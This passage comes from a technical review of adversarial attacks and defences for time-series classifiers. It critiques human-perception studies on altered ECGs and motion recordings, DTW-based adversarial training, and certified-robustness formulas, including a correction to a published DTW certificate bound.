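In the table, the smallest of the three changes depends on the measure. The offset is smallest under d_smooth and SBD, the zigzag under Wasserstein, and the shift under DTW, Fréchet, MSM and the statistics.

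The measures disagree because their formulas process the readings differently before adding anything up. Taking differences between neighbours turns an offset into zeros and doubles the height of a zigzag. With running totals, the zigzag cancels in pairs and the offset accumulates. DTW, Fréchet and MSM can match readings from different times, which removes most or all of the distance caused by the delay but does not help with the offset or the zigzag. The statistics ignore the order of the readings, so they cannot detect a delay.

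An attacker who minimises one of these measures will tend to choose the kind of perturbation it penalises least. A sawtooth or drift that has a low value under either d_smooth or the Wasserstein distance will have a high value under the other, and computing both takes only two passes through the signal.

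## Do people notice the difference? Tests on altered signals

Only a few researchers have shown altered time series to people and recorded their judgments. Three groups did so with ECGs between 2019 and 2023, and several others have used recordings of human motion since 2021. Their tasks varied, and choosing the closer match to an original tests something different from spotting a fake or making a diagnosis.

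### Choosing the closer of two altered ECGs

Chen and colleagues ran the largest ECG test. They recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each trial, a worker saw an original ECG and two altered versions, made by attacks that minimised different distances, and chose the version closer to the original. The test used 600 altered recordings for each distance, 50 for every pair of source and target classes. Five workers judged each set of three charts, which gave 3,000 votes per comparison and 9,000 in all.

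| Comparison | First wins with 4 or 5 votes | First wins with 3 | Second wins with 3 | Second wins with 4 or 5 | First wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_smooth against L2 | 58.67% | 22.67% | 8.66% | 10% | 81.34% |
| Combined against L2 | 65.5% | 18.5% | 8.17% | 7.83% | 84% |
| d_smooth against combined | 31.83% | 27.83% | 24.5% | 15.83% | 59.67% |

These percentages count majority decisions, which makes a moderate preference look stronger. If every worker had a 68% chance of choosing the d_smooth version, a majority of five workers would choose it 81% of the time. The breakdown in the table implies that d_smooth received between 64% and 78% of the individual votes when compared with L2, and between 52% and 61% when compared with the combined distance.

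Chen and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001, but their test assumes independent judgements. One worker could judge up to 60 sets in each comparison, and the 600 sets may come from as few as 200 original recordings. If the 600 sets carried no more information than 57 independent ones, one per worker, the preference for d_smooth over L2 would still be significant, but the preference for d_smooth over the combined distance would not.

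All three attacks succeeded almost every time, so the comparison was at nearly equal success rates. The settings penalised d_smooth less than L2, so its perturbations were probably larger, which makes its lead over L2 more convincing.

The combined distance's lead in the votes is harder to explain. On recordings this long, its printed formula is almost entirely the L2 term, and a lighter penalty alone should not make an alteration look closer to the original. The votes make more sense if the program averaged the L2 term over the readings.

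The workers judged which version was closer to the original, and they had to choose one even if both looked obviously altered. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that most people find d_smooth "more imperceptible". Including an unaltered copy among the choices would have shown how visible the changes were. The result counts against Gu and colleagues' expectation that slow changes are more conspicuous than fast ones, if the d_smooth attack favoured slow changes, as its formula encourages. It provides no evidence about delays, because none of these attacks was designed to move features in time.

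### Cardiologists' diagnoses

For their clinical test, Chen and colleagues chose 12 recordings, of which six were normal, three showed atrial fibrillation and three showed another rhythm. They altered each one under all three distances and shuffled the originals and altered versions together, making 48 recordings. Three cardiologists sorted them into the dataset's four classes. One cardiologist classified an original with atrial fibrillation as another rhythm, but in all 108 judgements of altered recordings, the cardiologists gave the altered version the same class as its original.

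This test measures label preservation, and L2 did as well as d_smooth, so the results cannot be used to rank the distances. The test also used only twelve recordings, so a distance that changed the diagnosis in a fifth of all recordings would still have a 7% chance of a perfect score. Each cardiologist saw four versions of the same recording, and anyone who recognised it could repeat the earlier answer.

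Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists relied on the intervals between spikes, while most of the perturbations lay in the troughs. This makes sorting signals into the four rhythm classes an easy test. A perturbation that raised the ST segment could make a signal look like a heart attack without changing its rhythm, and none of the four classes would cover that change.

The cardiologists also thought the subtle perturbations might be instrument noise, so they evidently saw some of them. A change with an innocent explanation may be enough for an attacker, but it is a weaker result than a change nobody sees.

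To test label preservation, Han and colleagues showed two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical system, 250 pairs of ECGs. Each pair contained an original and a version with a smooth perturbation, and the clinicians decided whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs (98.6%) did. This is a much larger sample, but the task is easier than diagnosing the altered ECG alone because the original is in view. The test also included only the smooth attack, so there is no PGD figure for comparison.

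### Telling real ECGs from altered ones

The same two clinicians also tried to pick out the altered ECG in each pair. They were right on 95% of 100 pairs made with PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%. We would expect a score of 62% if they recognized the altered ECG in 24% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. For PGD, the corresponding share is 90%.

Smoothing therefore made the attack much harder to spot, but did not hide it completely. The heart specialist identified 65% of the smooth examples, a score guessing would reach only about 0.2% of the time. The published paper's abstract nevertheless calls the altered ECGs "invisible to human expert evaluation", in the version reproduced by Evidation, a health-research company that employed one of the paper's authors. Smoothing also shrinks a perturbation, which may explain part of the improvement.

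This task mainly tests whether the altered trace looks natural. The clinicians could compare the two traces but weren't told which was the original. They could still have scored only 50% on a visibly changed trace if both versions looked like real heart recordings.

Wessell did not show participants the original beat for comparison. Six medical professionals at Emory University Hospital looked at 206 altered heartbeats and 13 real ones, each drawn as a plain black line, and marked each beat as natural or computer-generated. The altered beats came from attacks on three networks, using two datasets.

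| Source of the heartbeat | Called natural | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L2 attack | 72 of 180 | 40.0% |
| L∞ attack | 75 of 174 | 43.1% |
| Wasserstein attack | 77 of 168 | 45.8% |
| Real recording | 40 of 78 | 51.3% |

Four mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein scored between 42% and 45%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Even the 11-point gap between L2 and the real beats could be due to chance, partly because there were so few real beats. A study would need about 1,100 independent judgements per distance to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between L2 and Wasserstein.

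However, more judgements of the same kind might not help. The readers called real heartbeats artificial about half the time, so they may have had little idea what a natural one looks like. One of them told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience with single beats. The low scores for all the attacks therefore don't show that the perturbations were conspicuous. Wessell suggests showing readers the original next time and asking them to grade the amount of manipulation. That would remove some guesswork, but it would test closeness to the original rather than natural appearance.

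Pialla and colleagues judged the plots themselves, without participants, including the Beef series on which they could not see their smooth perturbation. They also plotted digits that people had written in the air, because anyone can read these. Their smooth attack fooled the network on 83% of the digits, and they saw no difference in the examples they plotted. But they had chosen those examples and knew which curves they had altered.

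They also argue that human judgement is not a good standard for most time series, because few people can classify the data. This is a fair objection to testing whether people would give an altered beef spectrum the same label, but researchers could still ask them whether two spectra look alike. Sokerin and colleagues call their attack concealed from human observers, but they score concealment with a trained network.

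### Tests on human motion

A motion-capture recording is also a set of time series, which give the position of each joint. People watch it as a moving stick figure, so a jagged perturbation appears as jitter.

*Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) introduced three tests that correspond closely to the three senses of similarity. The first measures label preservation by having viewers choose between the motion's original label and the network's wrong one. The second measures naturalness. The third measures closeness to the original. Viewers see the original motion on the left and decide whether the motion on the right is a changed version of it.

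*BASAR* (2021) used the same three tests with 50 people. In its closeness test, the motion on the right was sometimes an unaltered copy, so it is possible to count how often people reported a change that wasn't there. The naturalness test compared two versions of the attack, one of which pulled the altered motion back towards the range of natural movement. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), about a quarter of the participants had research experience in action recognition or adversarial attacks, so they probably knew better than most viewers what to look for.

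*Bones of Contention* (2025) tested an attack that alters only the joints that matter most to the network. The study used 80 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and discarded answers given in under eight seconds, since every motion lasted at least that long. In the label test, 92.5% chose the original label. Participants rated the altered motions about as natural as the real ones on a five-point scale. The p-value for the difference was 0.08, only slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the two looked equally natural.

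In the last task, viewers saw a real motion and its altered version together and tried to pick the real one. They were right 32.19% of the time. *Bones of Contention* presents this as a success because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. But a score this far below 50% suggests that viewers did see a difference and tended to mistake the altered motion for the real one.

Noise in the original data may also have helped hide the perturbations. The 2021 study excluded the NTU dataset from its tests with people because the motions in that dataset already jitter. *Bones of Contention* attacked networks trained on NTU, and its participants probably saw motions from it. A noisy ECG could hide a perturbation in the same way.

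Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, used a generative model to keep altered motions close to the range of natural ones. Volunteers saw batches of real and altered motions of the same action and picked out the ones they suspected were altered. They picked the new attack's motions least often. These motions were also the smoothest by a measure based on the fourth derivative of joint position, where lower scores mean smoother motion. They averaged 16 on one dataset, against 111 or more for the other attacks. This fits the idea that viewers notice jitter, but the attacks also differed in many other ways.

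### Comparing the designs

| Study | Viewers | Was the original in view? | Main sense tested | Equal attack success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, crowd | 57 lay people | Yes, identified | Closeness to the original | Nearly, 99.2% to 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, clinical | 3 cardiologists | Shuffled among the others | Label preservation | Nearly |
| Han and colleagues, same class | 2 clinicians | Yes | Label preservation | Only one attack |
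| Han and colleagues, real or altered | 2 clinicians | Yes, not identified | Natural appearance | No rate given for PGD |
| Wessell | 6 medical professionals | No | Natural appearance | Yes, with one exception |
| Chang and colleagues | Volunteers | Real motions mixed in | Natural appearance | No, 34% to 100% |

Attacks need to be compared at equal success rates because one that fails on the difficult examples can look subtler than one that succeeds on them. Wessell chose settings at which each attack succeeded on 90% to 95% of the examples, or 70% for one network that was hard to fool. The target was below 100% because, once an attack succeeds on every example, weakening the penalty on distortion only makes the perturbations larger. On the dataset with the smoothest motions, the attacks that Chang and colleagues compared succeeded between 34% and 100% of the time. If viewers saw only successful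 examples, the comparison favoured the weaker attacks, which had to fool the network only on the easier motions.

None of the ECG studies tested whether the size of the chart affected the answers. Wessell drew the heartbeats with Matplotlib, a plotting library that by default scales the vertical axis to fit each curve. With that setting, a uniform offset or a change in overall height would disappear from the picture.

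### A test that would separate the measures

An attack's output depends on the network, the search and the penalty weight as well as the distance, so a cleaner test of the distance would leave out attacks. Researchers would add chosen perturbations to real ECGs and increase each one until people noticed it with the original in view. If a distance measures closeness well, it should have about the same value at that point for every kind of change.

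Two sine waves would already separate three of the measures. Suppose that people begin to notice a 50 Hz hum at an amplitude of 0.05 millivolts on a recording sampled 300 times a second. The measures then predict very different thresholds for a 1 Hz wave:

- L2 predicts the same 0.05 millivolts.
- d_smooth predicts 2.4 millivolts, which would move the line 24 millimetres in each direction at the usual scale.
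- The Wasserstein distance predicts about 0.001 millivolts, or a hundredth of a millimetre.

Everyone would see the second, and no one would see the third, so neither d_smooth nor the Wasserstein distance can be right over this whole range of frequencies. The experiment would show whether the true threshold is above or below 0.05 millivolts, and by how much. If it is above, d_smooth at least has the direction right.

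Changes in timing would test whether the elastic measures match what people notice. DTW hardly distinguishes an ECG that starts late from one whose beats alternate between early and late, but move-split-merge does. Lay viewers could judge which of the two looks closer to the original, and cardiologists could judge whether the rhythm had changed.

Each sense of similarity needs its own task. For closeness, half of the trials should pair the original with an exact copy, so the researchers can count false alarms. For natural appearance, viewers should see one recording at a time, with as many real recordings as altered ones. For label preservation, cardiologists should diagnose each recording without seeing any other version of it, and the diagnoses they choose from should include conditions identified by the shape of the beat as well as its rhythm.

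Studies of altered images are useful precedents for tests on time series. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged whether 50 images had been altered, at several perturbation sizes. The same method would show how detection of altered ECGs rises with perturbation size. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that displays every image at a fixed size, mixes in unaltered ones and offers a "Cannot tell" button, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses. *SCOOTER* (2025) puts six attention checks among 106 images and excludes anyone who fails two or more.

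The charts should use a fixed scale and line width, and the test should use two magnifications, one showing the whole recording and one showing a few beats. Chen and colleagues could be right at one magnification and Gu and colleagues at the other. The analysis should account for differences among both viewers and recordings, since a thousand votes on ten ECGs provide little evidence about other ECGs.

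A second stage could compare attacks. Each attack would target the same network on the same recordings and have to reach the same logit margin, with its penalty weight tuned beforehand on other recordings. Viewers would see only the recordings on which every attack succeeded, and the researchers would report each attack's failures separately.

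## Training and certifying models under shape-based distances

The choice of distance also determines which altered signals a defender trains on. Adversarial training gives each altered signal the label of its original, so it helps only if that label is still correct. In the pulse example, an L2 budget large enough to include the one-step shift also includes a flat line, and training on that line with the label "pulse" teaches the network to classify flat signals as pulses.

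### Training on DTW-AR examples

Belkhouja and colleagues expected DTW to make such errors rarer. In 2022 they trained convolutional networks on examples from DTW-AR, their attack that fixes a random alignment path in advance, and on examples from older attacks. Training on DTW-AR examples did not lower accuracy on unaltered data for any of the five main datasets, whereas training on examples from each older attack lowered it for at least one dataset.

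| Dataset | Ordinary training, unaltered data | DTW-AR training, unaltered data | DTW-AR training, DTW-AR examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial Fibrillation | 40% | 42% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| ERing | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 92% |

The accuracy gains on unaltered data are small. The largest, on Heartbeat, is about ten more correct classifications out of 205 test recordings. About 72% of those recordings belong to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than the original network.

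In the last column, the network did better on altered signals than on unaltered ones for four datasets, which is odd because an attack should not make a recording easier to classify. Perhaps the altered signals carried traces of their original class, which the network learned to detect. Researchers call this label leaking, and Belkhouja and colleagues kept ε small in two of the older attacks partly to avoid it. The test would also have been easier if they attacked only recordings that the original network had classified correctly.

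The network trained on DTW-AR examples resisted fast gradient sign and PGD examples on almost every dataset. It also resisted a Carlini and Wagner attack that used soft-DTW as its distance, but DTW-AR could fool a network trained on examples from that attack. Training on the older attacks gave much less protection against DTW-AR. In black-box tests on recurrent and transformer networks, training on PGD or fast gradient sign examples lowered DTW-AR's success rate by at most 21 percentage points, and in one case not at all.

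These defence results are seriously limited because the test examples had already fooled the original network. A real attacker would build new examples against the retrained network, and the results don't show how well it would withstand them.

DTW-AR training also gave little protection against ordinary changes in timing. Belkhouja and colleagues made a second set of test signals by deleting random readings and resampling the rest to full length. The network trained on DTW-AR examples was three to six points less accurate on these signals than on unaltered ones. A network trained on such signals lost at most three points, but it recognised only 20% to 52% of DTW-AR examples.

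DTW examples could not fully replace L2 examples in training. DTW-AR includes a term that rewards L2 distance from the original signal. Training worked worst when this term was always active, because it then included no altered signals close to the originals in L2. It worked best with a mixture of settings.

### Training with all alignments at once

DTW-AR follows one alignment path at a time. In *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja and colleagues instead used the global alignment kernel, which adds up a contribution from every path:

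k(x, z) = the sum over all paths P of exp(−dist_P(x, z)/ν).

The distance is −ν · log k. This is the soft-DTW formula with ν in place of γ, but it uses the difference between each pair of points rather than its square. It falls below DTW by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of paths.

*Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) explains that the kernel can be positive definite, which lets it act as an inner product between signals. DTW lacks this property, which methods such as support vector machines need. Belkhouja and colleagues list it as an advantage, but their training method uses only the kernel's value and gradient.

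They train the network by solving

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · log k(x, x + δ) ].

Moving away from x lowers log k, so the inner attacker pays for distance at a rate set by λ.

The logarithm makes the gradient hard to estimate because its gradient is the gradient of k divided by k, and both are sums over all paths. A random sample of paths gives an unbiased estimate of each sum, but not of their ratio. For example, if two samples give estimates of 1 and 3 for k, the reciprocal of their average is 0.5, but the average of their reciprocals is 0.67. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore keep a running average of k for each training signal and update it with a few new paths at every step. The work per step then grows with the length of the signal instead of its square.

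They report sampling 15% of all alignments, which cannot be literally true. Even their shortest series, with 30 readings, has more than 10²¹ alignments, so they presumably sampled from a much smaller pool. They also prove that the method comes within ε of the best achievable loss in roughly 1/ε² steps. The proof assumes that the gradient vanishes only at a global optimum, which is a strong condition for a neural network.

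Their most useful experiment keeps the training method but replaces the kernel distance with L2. Networks trained with the kernel were clearly more robust on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and similarly robust on two other datasets. But the tests used random noise, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which all change values but not timing. It is not obvious why a distance that tolerates delays should help against these perturbations. Part of the reason may be that the same λ amounts to a different perturbation budget under each distance.

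### A certificate based on summary statistics

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, since a stronger attack may still succeed. Belkhouja and Doppa tried to provide a guarantee for their attack that preserves statistics such as the mean and skewness. Training on this attack had raised accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 97% for one network on Synthetic Control, and from 83% to 96% for another on Chlorine Concentration.

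To certify a prediction, they classify many noisy copies of a signal, some with noise centred on zero and others on a value μ. They use the most common class's lead over the second most common to calculate how large μ can be before the most common class might change. They conclude that the network gives the same class to every signal whose mean lies within that bound of the original's.

The conclusion is much too broad. The argument covers only offsets, because noise centred on μ has the same effect as adding an offset of μ to the signal. Unrelated signals can share the same mean, and after z-normalisation every recording has mean 0, so a valid certificate for one recording would imply that the network puts them all in the same class. Adding the standard deviation and skewness doesn't solve the problem, since reordering an ECG's samples changes none of these statistics.

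The printed formula also wrongly uses the covariance of the noise instead of its inverse, so the bound shrinks as the noise grows, when it should increase. Belkhouja and Doppa report a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of WISDM recordings, but this is not a useful guarantee.

### From an L2 guarantee to a DTW guarantee

Liu and colleagues published the first certificate for DTW. It applies to anomaly detectors, which assign a score f(x) to a stretch of readings and flag the stretch when its score exceeds a threshold.

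The method first smooths the detector by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, repeating this 1,000 times and taking the median of the scores. Liu and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because anomaly scores have no upper limit, so a few extreme values could distort the mean.

The noisy scores also show how far the median can move. If the signal changes by at most r in L2, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original's noisy scores:

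Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is still below the threshold, no change of L2 size 0.5 or less can raise an alarm. The largest r that passes this check is the certified L2 radius. Because the percentiles are estimates, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

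The next step converts r into a DTW radius. Liu and colleagues take the square root of the DTW total, so that it has the same units as L2, and let readings match only within a window of w steps. Uᵢ and Lᵢ are the highest and lowest original values in the window around reading i. An altered reading must pair with an original value in its window, so it differs from its match by at least its distance from the band between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. The square root of the summed squares of these distances is the Keogh lower bound, which never exceeds DTW and takes far less time to compute.

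If every signal farther than r from x in L2 has a Keogh bound of at least e, then any signal with a DTW distance below e is within r of x in L2. The L2 guarantee already covers such a signal, so the remaining task is to find e.

A reading can move some way without leaving its band. Call the longest such move Δᵢ, the larger of Uᵢ − xᵢ and xᵢ − Lᵢ. Then

R = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²), and M is the largest Δᵢ.

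R is the greatest L2 distance a signal can travel while its Keogh bound stays at zero. If r is no larger than R, the certified DTW radius is 0. Otherwise Liu and colleagues give

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

For the pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) with w = 1, the upper edge of the band is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the lower edge is 0 throughout. The peak can drop by 1 and each of its neighbours can rise by 1, so R = √3 ≈ 1.73 and M = 1. An L2 radius of 2 gives e = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, while an L2 radius of 1.5 gives e = 0.

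### The formula is too generous

The proof assumes that the Keogh bound for leaving the L2 ball is smallest when a single reading goes beyond its band. Spreading the excess over all the readings, in proportion to their Δᵢ, gives a smaller bound of r − R, which is the lowest possible. For the pulse, it is 0.268 instead of 0.414.

This can break the guarantee. For example, when x = (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3), w = 1 and r = 3.4, we have R = 2 and M = 1, so the formula gives e = 1.93. The signal (0, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3) is within that radius, at a DTW distance of 1.73 from x, but its L2 distance is 3.46, which exceeds r, so the L2 guarantee does not cover it. With e = r − R = 1.4, the DTW region stays inside the L2 ball, as the argument requires.

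The two formulas can give very different results on longer signals. If each of 50 readings can move by 0.1 within its band, R is 0.71. For an L2 radius of 1, the printed formula then gives 0.61, but the corrected one gives only 0.29.

### What a DTW certificate adds

Even the corrected DTW certificate covers no signal that the L2 certificate does not already cover, because its region lies inside the L2 ball by construction. At r = 1.5, the L2 certificate covers the one-step shift of the pulse, which is at L2 distance 1.41, while the DTW certificate has radius 0 and covers nothing.

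The DTW radius makes the L2 result easier to interpret. An engineer can't tell from an L2 radius alone whether a delay of four readings is safe, because that depends on the signal. A positive DTW radius means the L2 ball is large enough to contain every time distortion within the window.

That condition is hard to meet for signals with steep features. On the 30-second ECG used earlier, a window of a tenth of a second gives R ≈ 42 millivolts. With 1,000 noisy copies, r cannot exceed about 2.46σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 17 millivolts, which would hide the heartbeat. Even a window of three readings needs noise with a standard deviation of almost 3 millivolts. To protect against delays without so much noise, a defence would probably have to randomise the signal's timing as well as its values.

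### Certified radii on real data

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including readings from a Mars rover, a computer cluster and credit-card transactions. They used stretches of 50 readings, with w = 4 and σ = 0.5. The radii come from the printed formula, so most are probably too large.

| Detector | Average DTW radius, lowest to highest dataset | Share of stretches with a radius above 0 |
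|---|---|---|
| COUTA | 0.022 to 0.232 | 15% to 99.9% |
| TimesNet | 0.011 to 0.120 | 11% to 99% |
| DeepSVDDTS | 0.033 to 0.351 | 46% to 99% |

Some of the largest individual radii cannot be right under the stated settings. r can be at most 2.46σ, and e is never larger than r, so neither can exceed 1.23 at σ = 0.5. But the highest radius for DeepSVDDTS exceeds 2.2 on three datasets.

Because of the same limit, a stretch can get a certificate only if R is below 1.23, so in a single-channel stretch of 50 readings the typical Δᵢ must be below about 0.17. In the Mars rover data, which has 55 channels, it must be below about 0.02. The certificate therefore works mainly on nearly flat stretches. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute their weak results on two datasets to the number of channels and the variability of the data.

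Widening the window makes certification harder. On the computer-cluster data, COUTA's average radius fell from 0.090 at w = 2 to 0.074 at w = 10, and the certified share fell from 83% to 71%. On the UCR-1 dataset, raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 2 increased the average radius from 0.177 to 0.541 but lowered the F1 score from 0.949 to 0.821.

A certificate also does not show whether the detector is right. COUTA had a positive certified radius on 99.86% of the credit-card data, but its F1 score there was 0.003, compared with 0.192 without smoothing.

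### Where the F1 gain comes from

Liu and colleagues report that their defence improves F1 by up to 18.7% over a defence certified for Lp norms. The figure is in percentage points and comes from UCR-1. They attacked COUTA with DTW-AR at a DTW budget of 1.0:

| Dataset | No defence | Lp-certified defence | DTW-certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Computer cluster (SMD) | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
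| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW guarantee cannot explain the gain. The largest certified radius for COUTA on any of these four datasets was 0.534, so no stretch had a guarantee against an attack that used the whole budget. The method also calculates the radius after the detector decides, and the radius never changes that decision.

The smoothing is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues take the median of the noisy scores and add a denoising step, while the Lp method they compare with normally takes a mean. On UCR-1, their smoothing raised COUTA's F1 score from 0.672 to 0.949 without an attack, and the score under attack was 0.948. On the Mars rover data, the score was higher under attack (0.784) than without one (0.706), so differences between runs may also be large.

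If both defences used the same smoothing, they would make the same decisions and differ only in the distance measure used for their guarantees.

### What a certificate for d_smooth would need

The conversion that Liu and colleagues use for DTW always gives a certified radius of 0 for d_smooth. It takes the lowest d_smooth score among signals farther than r from the original in L2, and a steep enough ramp is that far away and scores 0.

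A network could ignore ramps and offsets if it first subtracted the best-fitting straight line from every signal. But large, slow curves would remain, so a useful certificate still needs a limit on amplitude.

Chen and colleagues' combined score, d_smooth + 0.01 · ‖δ‖₂², is always at least 0.01 · ‖δ‖₂², so a certified L2 radius of r gives a certified radius of 0.01r² under the score. For r = 2 that radius is 0.04, which includes the zigzag version of the pulse (0.039) but not the shift (1.22). Every signal within the new radius was already inside the L2 ball.

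Changing the noise would achieve more. Gaussian smoothing protects a round region because it adds the same amount of noise in every direction. Noise that is stronger along slowly varying perturbations and weaker along jagged ones protects a region that extends further in the slowly varying directions. If the score has the form δᵀAδ and the matrix A is invertible, noise with covariance σ²A⁻¹ gives a certificate for that score. For d_smooth alone, A is not invertible, and the noise would need infinite variance along ramps and offsets. Adding the amplitude term makes A invertible.

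Its weight then determines which changes the region contains. On the thirty-second ECG, a weight of 0.01 gives a breathing drift of 0.15 millivolts a higher score than an ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts in every beat. Any budget large enough to include the harmless drift would therefore also include the raised ST segment, which can indicate a heart attack, and a network certified over that region could not change its prediction in response.

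Lowering the weight on the average squared change to 0.0001 reverses the order. The score is then d_smooth plus 0.0001 times the average squared change, which gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the drift and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the raised ST segment, so a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶ includes the drift and excludes the raised segment. With 1,000 noisy copies, certifying that budget requires about 0.4 millivolts of noise, nearly all of it below 5 Hz. An L2 certificate covering the same drift would require about 4 millivolts of noise at all frequencies, and its region would include the raised segment. Experiments would need to check whether a network could still read an ECG with 0.4 millivolts of slow noise added.
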